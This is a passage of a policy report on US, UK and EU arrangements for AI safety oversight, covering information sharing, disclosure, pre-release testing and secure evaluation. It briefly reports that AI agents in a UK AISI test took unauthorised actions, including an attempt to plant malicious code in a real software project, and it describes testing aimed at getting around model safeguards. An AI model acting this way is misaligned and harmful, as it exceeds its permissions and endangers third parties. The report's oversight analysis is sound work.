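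A certification consortium would require more of its members. In the version Mitch and colleagues describe, a company registers a model, assesses its own security and undergoes an outside audit. A committee reviews the result, and a public registry lists the companies that pass. If a company later stops meeting the requirements, the consortium can demand corrections, suspend the certificate and tell the public.

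Mitch and colleagues expect companies to have little reason to join the consortium, since the main penalty for staying out is a poorer reputation. The consortium might keep its standards low to avoid driving members away. But companies may follow rules more faithfully if they helped write them, and their engineers know which measures are workable.

Federal authorisation gives companies a stronger reason to comply, because a developer that loses it also loses government sales. Mitch and colleagues would build it into an existing programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies. Authorisation would not affect a developer that doesn't want federal business, and very strict standards could persuade others to give up that business.

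The White House's September 2026 accord with six companies also includes outside evaluation, but the Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. In Mitch and colleagues' terms, the accord has requirements but no settled means of verification and enforcement.

### Statutes in the United States and Europe

Of the six forms, only a statute can bind a developer that does not want to take part. The main American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most capable models to disclose information about those models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and undergo outside review.

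The government would license competing organisations to carry out the reviews, and could revoke a reviewer's licence if its work proved unreliable. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this approach, argues that competing reviewers can improve their methods faster than Congress can rewrite a law. Fathom wants the bill changed to give officials more ways to make companies fix a weakness before a catastrophe is imminent.

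The Act would be less open than its supporters suggest. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026), review reports would go to an Under Secretary and be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The public could read a developer's promises, but not necessarily the reviewers' findings.

An earlier, broader draft of the legislation would have given CAISI a basis in law and authorised $100 million a year for it, ten times its present allocation. CAISI would also have certified the outside reviewers, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought Congress could vote on a combined AI bill in December. If Congress does not pass the Act before new members take office in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame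 and colleagues, 2026) reported that Democratic leaders had not yet decided whether a special panel or the existing committees should handle AI.

The European Union already has a statute, the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To escape these duties, a developer would have to stop supplying the European market rather than just cancel an agreement.

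European officials can therefore demand access that UK AISI has to negotiate. But the Act leaves national security to the member states, and the Commission has no intelligence service, so it cannot offer companies intelligence warnings in return. A developer that could be fined also has reason to have lawyers review every answer. UK AISI can talk more candidly with a willing company, but it cannot compel an unwilling one to talk.

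### A civilian or an intelligence host

Nolan reported that Trahan argued that oversight of AI belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". A national security agency may also give less attention to other harms. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a security matter was overshadowing risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both protects American systems and collects intelligence by getting into foreign ones. A flaw that a developer wants everyone to fix may be useful to the agency if left unfixed.

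On the other hand, the NSA is hard to replace for judging models' advanced cyber abilities. An intelligence agency can compare what a model does with what hostile states are attempting. It already has secure computers, cleared staff and experience of keeping secrets, much of which a civilian body with $10 million a year has to borrow.

CAISI's civilian status has not made it independent. In April 2026 its new director lost the job within days of starting. The successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now also serves as acting director. In June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

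The director's dismissal shows that the director had little protection. The Associated Press did not give a reason for it, so it should not be treated as punishment for an unwelcome finding. Some people think closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more attention and money, and it plainly needs both. But a developer or foreign government relying on the centre's results would want to know whether anyone could suppress them.

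A civilian agency that draws on intelligence specialists is probably the best host, as long as a law secures its budget and requires it to report. CAISI's taskforce already brings such specialists together. Without that law, moving the work from the NSA to a civilian agency would leave the White House with much the same control over it.

### Public or secret rules

Governments have good reasons to hide some things. A developer that knew the exact benchmark could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a hostile state could learn from it which kinds of attack worry the NSA. The names of trusted partners can also reveal a developer's customers. The government gave this as a reason for withholding the names, which officials had drawn from confidential customer lists.

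The reason for keeping the whole framework secret is less clear. In August a White House official told Axios that the government did not have to broadcast a document just because it was unclassified. By October the government was withholding the framework partly under an exemption for classified national security information. The official may have been speaking loosely. Either way, outsiders can't tell which parts would be dangerous to release.

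On 9 September, 28 organisations asked the president to publish the framework. The signatories of ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) range from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Center for American Progress. They accept that officials may need to withhold some parts, but want to see the standards, requirements, structure and working details. They add that Congress needs the same information to write a law.

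Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and refuses it to the other's. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the public could not rule it out. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026), which usually has little in common with the Center for American Progress, objects that outsiders cannot learn what the evaluation criteria are, who takes part or why a model passed.

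A more immediate concern for foreign governments is whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with them, a question Conner (2026) raises in *The Many Open Questions*. If it does, UK AISI could lose access to American models without any change to its own agreements.

A sensible division would be to keep the benchmark, the threshold and customers' names secret but publish the procedure. Developers and the public could then see who decides, how long a review may take, what makes an organisation eligible to be a trusted partner and how a company can challenge a decision. A congressional committee could inspect the secret parts.

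### Few or many members

A small group can agree quickly, and each new member adds to the risk that an unreleased model or an intelligence report will leak. Only a few companies currently build models likely to pass the NSA's threshold, so an agency with limited staff may reasonably begin with them.

Smaller developers worry more about how exclusion affects their business than about missing the tests. Some told Nolan that customers might prefer models that seem to have government approval. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) makes the same complaint about the rules, which the largest companies have read but most open-source developers have not. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that a company left out of the August briefing might have to decide whether to volunteer for a process it had not seen.

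Exclusion can also help a small company by sparing it delay and paperwork. The FRONTIER Act would deliberately exempt smaller developers by covering only those that invest heavily in AI research and development. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Rep. Obernolte's office presents the exemption as a way to let small developers build products instead of dealing with red tape. Because the bill is public, a small developer can find out when the duties would begin to apply to it.

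Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest case. They appear to fall outside the August framework, according to Nolan, and even companies that work with them were unsure whether they could submit one. A developer can add safeguards to a closed model after release but cannot recall every downloaded copy of an open one, so testing before release is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one of similar ability. Leaving out open models also excludes Chinese models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, though a voluntary American scheme would have little influence over those companies anyway.

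The size of the group should depend on what its members exchange. Secret testing can be limited to developers whose models approach the threshold, whether or not they plan to release the weights. Every developer should have access to the entry rules and to any warnings that are safe to circulate. A small company should be able to submit a model and get a written answer on whether it qualifies, without needing a White House invitation.

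## Deciding what information is shared, with whom and when

An agreement that only promises to "share relevant information" leaves whoever is on duty to decide what to share, with whom and when. Partners can exchange five main kinds of information, which differ in how quickly they lose value and how much harm a leak would do. A list of hostile accounts may be useless after a week, whereas an explanation of how a model helped to design a pathogen stays dangerous for years.

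### Terms for each kind of information

A new partnership could begin with terms like these and adjust the deadlines after a few months. Any shorter deadline set by law takes priority.

| Information | Trigger | Sender and recipient | First deadline | Leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of malign actors | Investigators link an account to an attack, a weapon or a foreign intelligence service | Developer or cloud provider to a security agency, with a shorter version for other developers | 24 hours if harm looks imminent, otherwise weekly | Records of uninvolved customers |
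| Dangerous-capability findings | A test result crosses a line agreed in advance | Developer to CAISI and the government's specialists in that danger | Three days, and always before release | Model weights, training methods and usable weapons instructions |
| Incidents | Someone steals weights, a model injures people, or a model escapes its controls | Developer to the authority named in law, with a copy to CAISI | 24 hours for the known facts, 30 days for the analysis | Guesses about the cause |
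| Software vulnerabilities | A second person reproduces the flaw | Finder to the software's maker, and to CISA if many products are affected | At once if attackers are using it, otherwise a week | Working attack code, except for those fixing the flaw |
| Government intelligence | An agency learns that a partner is a target, or that attackers are using its model | Agency to named company staff | The same day if an attack is under way | Sources and methods |

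Staff can check whether each trigger has been met. Engineers can agree on whether a test score passed a set threshold, but they could argue for days about whether a result is "significant".

One episode can also set off several triggers for sharing information. An account used to probe a water company's login pages is a sign of a malign actor. If the user discovers an unknown flaw in the login software, the software's maker also needs to know. If the user then gets in and stops a pump, the AI developer may have an incident to report.

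Hersman would limit companies' reports to material such as suspicious patterns, high-risk prompts and outputs, and evidence of foreign targeting. She would exclude identifiable user logs and proprietary information. These limits work for a first report, but an agency often cannot match a pattern to a known attacker without a payment detail or network address. The company can therefore send the pattern first, and supply identifying details of the suspect account only if the agency recognises the pattern and has legal authority to request them.

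### Continuing exchange and formal incident reports

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* separates three activities. Information sharing, which includes warnings, is continuous, runs in several directions and depends on trust. Companies and officials often confuse it with incident reporting, which begins after a defined event, goes from the company to an authority, and usually fulfils a legal duty. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it, and a government that can receive reports may not have the staff to help.

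The Forum warns against designing information exchanges that accidentally trigger reporting duties. If a company had to file a formal report whenever it mentioned a near miss to other developers, its lawyers would soon tell staff to stop mentioning near misses. But if informal sharing is separate from formal reporting, companies could abuse this by discussing a serious incident among themselves and never reporting it. An agreement should therefore state that telling a partner informally never replaces a legally required report.

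In March 2025, the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats of unauthorised access to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes. For example, a company that hears of a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's refusals) may test its own model against it, but may not use the report in its advertising.

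The Forum piloted the exchange among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It says the first year led to concrete security improvements but doesn't describe any, and it is still exploring how to share information with governments. A warning shared among these companies may therefore never reach CAISI or a developer outside the group, such as xAI. A government partner should ask each member to name someone who will pass such warnings on.

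### Coordinated disclosure of dangerous capabilities

When researchers find a software flaw, they commonly tell the maker in private and publish only after it has had time to issue a fix. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, adapted this practice to dangerous abilities in AI models. Their process has four steps:

1. A finder, such as a developer's testing team or an independent researcher, gathers evidence that a model can do something dangerous.
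2. The finder reports it to a coordinator inside the US government, either voluntarily or because a rule requires it.
3. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the important ones to defenders, meaning the agencies and companies that can reduce the danger.
4. The defenders respond before the ability becomes public. Agencies can strengthen likely targets, developers can restrict the model, and cloud providers can add security or enforce limits on its use.

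In one example, testers discover before release that a model is good at cyber-attacks. Government and developers then use that ability to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

The United States has since built some of these parts, but not as one system.

| Part of the 2024 proposal | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Compulsory capability reports | The federal requirement ended when Trump revoked Biden's order. California requires reports of critical incidents |
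| One coordinator, assigned by Congress | CAISI is industry's main contact, but the NSA judges cyber abilities, and both roles come from the administration |
| A lead agency for each kind of danger | Executive Order 14409 assigns agencies for cyber risks only |
| A shared vocabulary for sorting reports | Frontier Model Forum members use three broad categories, and the NSA's cyber threshold is secret |
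| A clearinghouse | One exists for software flaws, but not for model capabilities |

Many experts interviewed by O'Brien and colleagues complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Companies afraid of being punished for not reporting would then report too much, while those unsure whether legal protections covered a report would withhold it. The NSA's secret threshold creates a similar problem, because a developer cannot tell whether its model is close to it.

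The process also assumes that defenders can have a useful head start, which is doubtful for open tools. In O'Brien and colleagues' other example, an improved open-source biology program helps users design pathogens, and governments could only follow progress and gradually develop countermeasures. The head start may be short even with closed models, because a competitor may be about to make the same discovery.

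### The clearinghouse for software flaws

Section 2(d) of the White House order gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to stop several teams from scanning for the same flaws, confirm that reported flaws are real, and coordinate repairs so that the most urgent come first.

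The White House launched its AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on 14 July 2026, 12 days after the deadline. It promised "prioritized and actionable" information for defenders in government and business, according to ABA Banking Journal's *White House announces cybersecurity clearinghouse for software patches* (2026). Officials said engineers from government and business would rank and fix flaws together, but they declined to name the companies, according to Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026). Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them. At launch, the administration had not specified which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

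CISA and the Treasury have since launched software that takes in reports, checks them and removes duplicates. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, reports that meet the standard then become cases in VINCE, the platform CISA already used to coordinate disclosure. CISA needed the extra tool because AI was finding so many flaws. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) said the government's promises were overblown, but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

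The clearinghouse has improved how the government sorts reports, but there is little evidence yet that it speeds up repairs. To show that it does, CISA would have to publish how many reports proved real and how long the fixes took.

A central database of unfixed security flaws is an obvious target for thieves. Before contributing, a company should ask who can read its reports and whether an intelligence agency is allowed to exploit a flaw before the maker has fixed it.

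### Passing intelligence from the state to companies

Sending information from agencies to companies is harder, because the people who could use it often lack permission to see it. The main remedy is a tear line, a line in a classified report that separates the full text from a less secret version below it, which agencies may pass on.

Suppose the NSA intercepts messages in which foreign hackers discuss using a developer's model to write malicious code. Above the tear line, its report names the group and describes the intercepted messages. Below it, the agency tells the developer to look for accounts that joined through a certain reseller, work within certain hours and ask the model for changes to a particular type of program. The developer can search for these accounts without learning how the NSA knew.

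Deciding how much to put below the line is difficult. If only four people knew about the reseller, mentioning it might show the hackers that someone had intercepted their messages. If the agency leaves it out, the remaining description might fit thousands of innocent programmers. The agency should ask a cleared employee of the developer to check the text before it goes out, since that person knows whether the company's engineers could act on it.

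Hersman expects the number of cleared company staff to stay small. She proposes a core of cleared experts, plus one-time briefings for people who need to know about a single matter. For example, an expert on a model's biology safeguards might attend one briefing about a suspected plot without getting continuing access to intelligence. Hersman also wants agencies to lower a report's classification automatically over time.

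Staff who aren't American citizens usually can't attend even that briefing. Hersman thinks it's unrealistic to spread sensitive intelligence widely inside developers, especially where foreign nationals work. A colleague with a clearance may then have to tell an engineer to block something without explaining why. The engineer can do this but can't judge whether it will also block legitimate customers, or notice that the attackers have switched to a slightly different method. If the best specialist is a foreign national, the agency should write the part below the tear line with that person's job in mind, and let the specialist send questions back through someone with a clearance.

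### Hersman's threat fusion centre

Hersman wants to put these arrangements in a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center, with cleared staff from companies and government, secure computers and shared governance. It would combine companies' observations with secret intelligence, run classified tests of models, and issue warnings in a crisis. She would start with biological risks. Her model is the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together analysts from several agencies under legal rules that protect information about Americans. Combining anonymised data inside the centre would also carry less competition-law risk than sharing it directly between rivals.

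Her firewall against punishing companies would also bar agencies from using the shared data for law enforcement. The centre would take no part in collecting foreign intelligence or in domestic policing. The firewall is hard to apply to particular cases.

Suppose a developer reports a customer who asked how to spread a pathogen through a building's ventilation. Taken literally, the firewall would prevent the police from using the report against the customer. Hersman also wants the centre to pass on warnings, so she presumably means the firewall to protect the company, not the customer. The written terms would have to make this clear.

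A harder case, similar to the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models, arises when a developer reports a way around its safeguards and the government responds with export controls. If officials described this as prevention, a ban on punitive use would not apply, but the company would lose just as much business. The firewall should therefore cover any restriction based on a shared report, with an exception for imminent danger. To use the exception, a named senior official would have to give the company written reasons and a chance to reply.

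A company would also struggle to prove that an agency had broken the rule, because the agency might have learned the same fact elsewhere. The centre would need to log who opened each report and let an independent inspector compare the log with later action against the company.

Even with these changes, the centre would be most useful for biological and chemical threats, since for cyber-attacks it would partly duplicate existing channels.

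### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

The largest recent exchange between AI companies and the US government began in the summer, months before the public heard of it. Anthropic and OpenAI discovered weaknesses in internet cryptography while testing models they had not yet released. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios article reposted on LessWrong by interstice (2026), reports that these companies, and to a lesser extent Google, told the NSA and CAISI that their models were advancing unexpectedly fast in the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

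Normal software disclosure did not suit this discovery because the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so no single maker could issue a patch. Organisations have to replace the affected methods with post-quantum cryptography, which takes years. Post-quantum cryptography relies on different mathematics and is also designed to resist future quantum computers.

Only weeks before December, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, according to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The agency also wanted any further research to be done by a small team working closely with it. VandeHei reported that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the results. A company that reports a dangerous discovery may therefore face pressure to stop the work that produced it,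 and a firewall against punishment would not prevent that pressure.

On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the same day the NSA urged the owners of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA told them to list the cryptography they depended on and include the new standards in their purchases. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* adds that they should isolate and monitor anything they could not fix at once.

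The agencies did not name the companies or the affected algorithms. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI identified themselves in a joint statement but still withheld the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. VandeHei reported that the NSA's warning came sooner than even the companies expected, although they had consulted with the government. A disclosure agreement should therefore state who chooses the publication date and how much notice the others get.

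Withholding the details probably did defenders little harm, because the remedy was the same whichever algorithm was weak, but it made the warning hard to interpret. On 30 November Anthropic had published separate research on a theoretical attack against some post-quantum methods, after showing it to outside cryptographers and the government. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, could not tell whether the official warning referred to that research. Czech Television reported, in ČT24's *USA a Německo vyzývají k rychlému přechodu na odolnější šifrování*, that the American and German authorities were responding to the research.

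On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, cleared up part of the confusion by telling journalists that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the published research. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms and referred questions about the discoverers to the NSA. Britain kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems.

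German officials appeared to have less information. Reuters' *L'agence allemande chargée de la cybersécurité préconise une transition rapide* reports that the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) was examining public claims that someone had broken RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard. Faisal's summary indicates that nobody had. The BSI based its assessment on available information and agreed with partner agencies' recommendations, so it may have received some private guidance. It warned that fast progress in AI might require shorter deadlines. *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* (Claessens, 2026) reports that the European Commission said it shared the American concerns.

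Investors had even less information. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. CNA reported that officials and the companies that had signed the White House accord repeated the government's reassurance at a meeting on 3 December. Two days later, the companies and the administration issued coordinated statements to calm people.

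The companies warned the government early, and the secret held for months. The partners handled the public announcement less well. The British clarification revealed nothing about the method, so the American agencies could have included the same sentence in their first statement. They could also have given every allied cyber agency an agreed text a day earlier, with permission to deny specific false rumours.

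### Late reports, silence, floods and leaks

Companies often report late because they want to understand a problem before admitting to it. A very short deadline can make this worse if the form asks for a cause that nobody knows yet. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that such deadlines produce premature, unreliable reports. A first notice should therefore contain only what happened, when, and whether it is continuing. The deadline should run from when an employee with security duties first suspects a qualifying event, not from when lawyers confirm it.

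An exchange can also fail because one side only receives information. If a developer sends 50 reports and hears nothing back, its investigators will reasonably spend their time on something else. Secrecy may prevent an agency from explaining what it did with a report, but the agency can usually say whether the report was new, useful or in need of more detail. A partnership could require that answer within 30 days and publish the share of reports that got one.

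Too many reports can be as bad as too few. Suppose 100 of a developer's 100 million users are planning attacks. An automatic detector catches 90 of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. The developer would have about 100,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct. Checking them at ten minutes each would take one person, working full time, almost nine years.

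If human investigators first remove 99.9% of the false alarms but also wrongly discard 18 real attackers, the agency receives about 172 reports, of which 72 are correct. This list is much better, but the agency might have been able to match the 18 missing attackers to its intelligence files. To cover such cases, the developer can keep the discarded flags for a limited time and search them when an agency sends a specific pattern.

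Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking a report in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five recipients and almost 40% with 50. A warning about hostile accounts is worth the risk of wide circulation because many defenders need it and it soon goes out of date. A finding about pathogens should go to a few named people, who should decide in advance what they will say publicly if it leaks.

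## Giving early access to unreleased models

Evaluators have to use an unreleased model to find out what it can do. The main reason to test before release is that the developer can still strengthen the safeguards or postpone the launch. By May 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to voluntary testing by the US government, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI also voluntarily give UK AISI early access to their main models, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

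### From the agreement to the report

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the British procedure as of 2024. Staff design the tests, settle the scoring and draft the report before they see the model, a practice they call preregistration. This saves time when a launch is close and makes it harder to change the tests or scoring after seeing the results. Staff also run the same tests on public models, and sometimes on people, for comparison.

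The simplest way for a developer to provide access is to let evaluators use the model remotely, as a customer would, without handing over the weights. The alternative is to give evaluators a copy of the weights. CAISI's May 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments, but NIST does not specify whether the weights move there. Evaluators cannot send classified questions to a company's ordinary servers, so the developer would have to install a copy of the model in a government facility or run it on machines approved for classified work.

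UK AISI asks for two versions of each model, the one customers will get and one with reduced safeguards that is meant to help with any request. If a model refuses all 200 of an evaluator's questions about nerve agents, it may lack useful knowledge, or it may have a great deal that its safeguards block. Testing the reduced-safeguard version shows which is true, and attacking the customer version shows how well its safeguards hold. The institute also wants to be able to train the model further, because a determined criminal might do the same.

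CyberScoop reported that in 2025 some developers gave government researchers models, training data and the classifiers that detect dangerous requests. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also lists non-public tools and details of the safeguards. With this information, an evaluator can look for the weakest point instead of guessing where it is.

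Specialists from other agencies may join CAISI's evaluations through the TRAINS Taskforce, so CAISI can run the model while a weapons or cyber specialist judges its answers. A developer should ask which agencies will take part in each test, since it may have an agreement with only one of them.

The British institute arranged its tests in three tiers, and a worrying or surprising result in one led to the next.

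| Tier | What evaluators do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Run automated questions and tasks on many subjects | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report |
| Standard | Draw out the model's full abilities by hand, invent new attacks on its safeguards and study individual answers | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Bring in specialists for long attacks, and sometimes compare how well people do a task with and without the model | Several weeks |

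In a typical automated task, an AI agent (a model that can take actions by itself) must break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text. Such tasks are easy to repeat and score. But a model may do badly because the evaluators gave it poor instructions or tools, and after a poor result nobody takes a closer look. The institute did not know how often this happened, and it called the tiers a work in progress.

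When evaluators test a model before release, the developer learns about weaknesses in time to repair them. NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic described concrete security improvements that followed tests by CAISI and UK AISI. These accounts come from the partners themselves, so they are better evidence that the tests found real faults than that the companies would have missed those faults without the tests. Evaluators withhold some of their methods so that nobody can train a model to pass the tests.

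The public may learn much less from these tests. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing in April 2026. It published its findings six days after the company announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). By contrast, the White House framework doesn't require the government or a company to publish results or even disclose that a review took place, CBS News reported. OpenAI's Sam Altman volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive", but outsiders can't learn from that what was tested. An agreement could at least require a public notice listing the version, the dates and the dangers covered, so that customers could see how long the testing lasted.

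Voluntary access can also stop without much explanation. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI, although similar American organisations had access. This was the first Anthropic model that the institute had missed, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, and the reason was still unclear when the story appeared. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra the week before. Ticong (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that a later review can still find problems, but the institute had lost the chance for its findings to change the safeguards before launch.

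An agreement should specify whether it covers upgrades as well as new models, and require the developer to explain any skipped test. It should also define what the evaluators are testing, because a model that only answers questions may be much less dangerous than the same model with internet access, passwords and permission to run programs.

### Protecting the model and the test

The developer wants to protect its weights, and the evaluator wants to protect its questions. No single measure does both jobs completely.

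| Protection | What it stops | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Evaluators, or thieves in their systems, copying the weights | The questions, which pass through the developer's computers |
| Secure facility | Outsiders reaching the model or secret test material over a network | Anything that a person with permission to enter takes out |
| Access logs | Nobody directly, but they deter misuse and help investigators trace it | The questions, if the logs record them |
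| Insider controls | Staff with no part in the test learning about it | Misuse by staff who do have a part |
| Sealed computing | Each side seeing the other's model or questions | Whatever leaks through the results or the timing of the computation |

UK AISI has simple insider controls. It divides staff into groups, keeps a list of who belongs to each, and lets people see only what their role requires. It also gives every major developer and every pre-release test a code name, so someone who glimpses an email will not learn which company is about to launch a new model. That information could be valuable to a competitor or an investor.

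The developer and the evaluator can disagree about logging. The developer wants a record of everyone who used its model, while the evaluator wants a guarantee that the developer won't record the questions. A log of names and times, without the content of requests, satisfies both, but the evaluator still has to trust that the developer keeps no other record.

Sealed computing would make this trust less necessary. In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, to study tests in which the model, data or questions stay confidential. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) gives intellectual property and national security among the reasons for keeping them so. OpenMined's method relies on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI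 Evaluation*, describe how a test works:

1. Each side supplies a made-up stand-in for its secret material, which a researcher uses to write the test program.
2. Both sides inspect the program and the rules for its use, and approve them.
3. The enclave produces cryptographic proof that it is running exactly the software they approved.
4. The real model and questions enter in encrypted form. The program runs, the authorised people receive the results, and the enclave shuts down and erases everything else.

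UK AISI and Anthropic tried this in 2024 with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. Creating and approving the test took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Only 71 seconds of that went to moving the data and running the test. People spent the rest agreeing what to run, which would presumably take far longer if the model or data were secret.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind used double-blind evaluation on a commercial model. The evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see their questions, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the evaluators were Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the organisation AVERI.

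This is a real advance, but Flash-Lite is a small model that was already on sale. The largest models run across many chips, and Trask and colleagues warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal proprietary information. The method also suits a fixed list of questions better than a specialist who chooses each question after reading the previous answer. For now it could protect light testing, but the deeper tiers will still depend on trust, secure rooms and legal duties of secrecy.

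Besides securing the model and the test, evaluators have to keep the model from harming people. In July 2026 UK AISI gave agents open internet access with some safeguards off, and in 122 runs they took 19 unauthorised actions, including an attempt to plant malicious code in a real software project, as Ticong recounts. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that the institute found no resulting harm and is adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls.

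### What the 30-day window can cost

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported some of the unpublished rules for handling models during the 30-day government review under the White House order. The models must stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models".

Axios did not specify whose employees the rule would cover. Nolan took it to mean the developer's own staff, which would make it unusually strict. Companies often use a model internally before they sell it, and Nolan notes that many earlier proposals for overseeing AI failed to address this. Limiting staff access would reduce the risk that an untested model does damage inside the company. But it could be the part of the review that hurts the company most, because researchers would lose their best tool for building the next model.

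Staff have to repair the faults that evaluators find, so a complete ban on their using the model would make little sense. The written terms should list what staff may still do with it, such as safety testing, repairs and preparing the launch, and specify whether they may use it for other research.

The cost of waiting depends on how fast competitors improve. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In one month the leading models therefore improve by a factor of:

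2^(1/3.6) ≈ 1.2

If a model can handle ten-hour tasks when it is ready, the trend will have reached about twelve hours by the time a 30-day review ends, leaving the model about a month behind the trend.

If a developer's rivals are three months behind, waiting a month uses up a third of its lead, unless the rivals wait too. If two American companies both submit their models, each loses a month of sales but neither gains on the other. Companies outside the framework, including the developers of open-weight models, gain on both. The developer doesn't lose research time, because it can spend the month working on its next model unless the rule on employees interferes.

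Giving a government 30 days of early access can delay a release by much less than 30 days, because a newly trained model is rarely ready to sell. If the developer needs another 25 days anyway for its own safety tests, fixes and launch preparations, and does this work during the access period, the added delay is only five days.

| When the government's 30 days begin | Extra delay |
|---|---|
| Ten days before the developer's final 25 days of work | None |
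| On the same day as that work | 5 days |
| After the developer has finished | 30 days |

If evaluators find a serious fault, repairing it may cause a longer delay, but a responsible developer would have wanted to fix the fault anyway.

Officials appear to prefer late testing, and in August they reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing the final version gives more reliable results because late changes can alter what a model does. Late testing also overlaps less with the developer's own work and leaves less time to fix problems.

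UK AISI considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier version similar to the final model. It had no settled way to decide how similar the proxy had to be. Evaluators could run the slow tests on the proxy and repeat the quick automated ones on the final version. If the scores differed sharply, they would repeat the slow tests as well.

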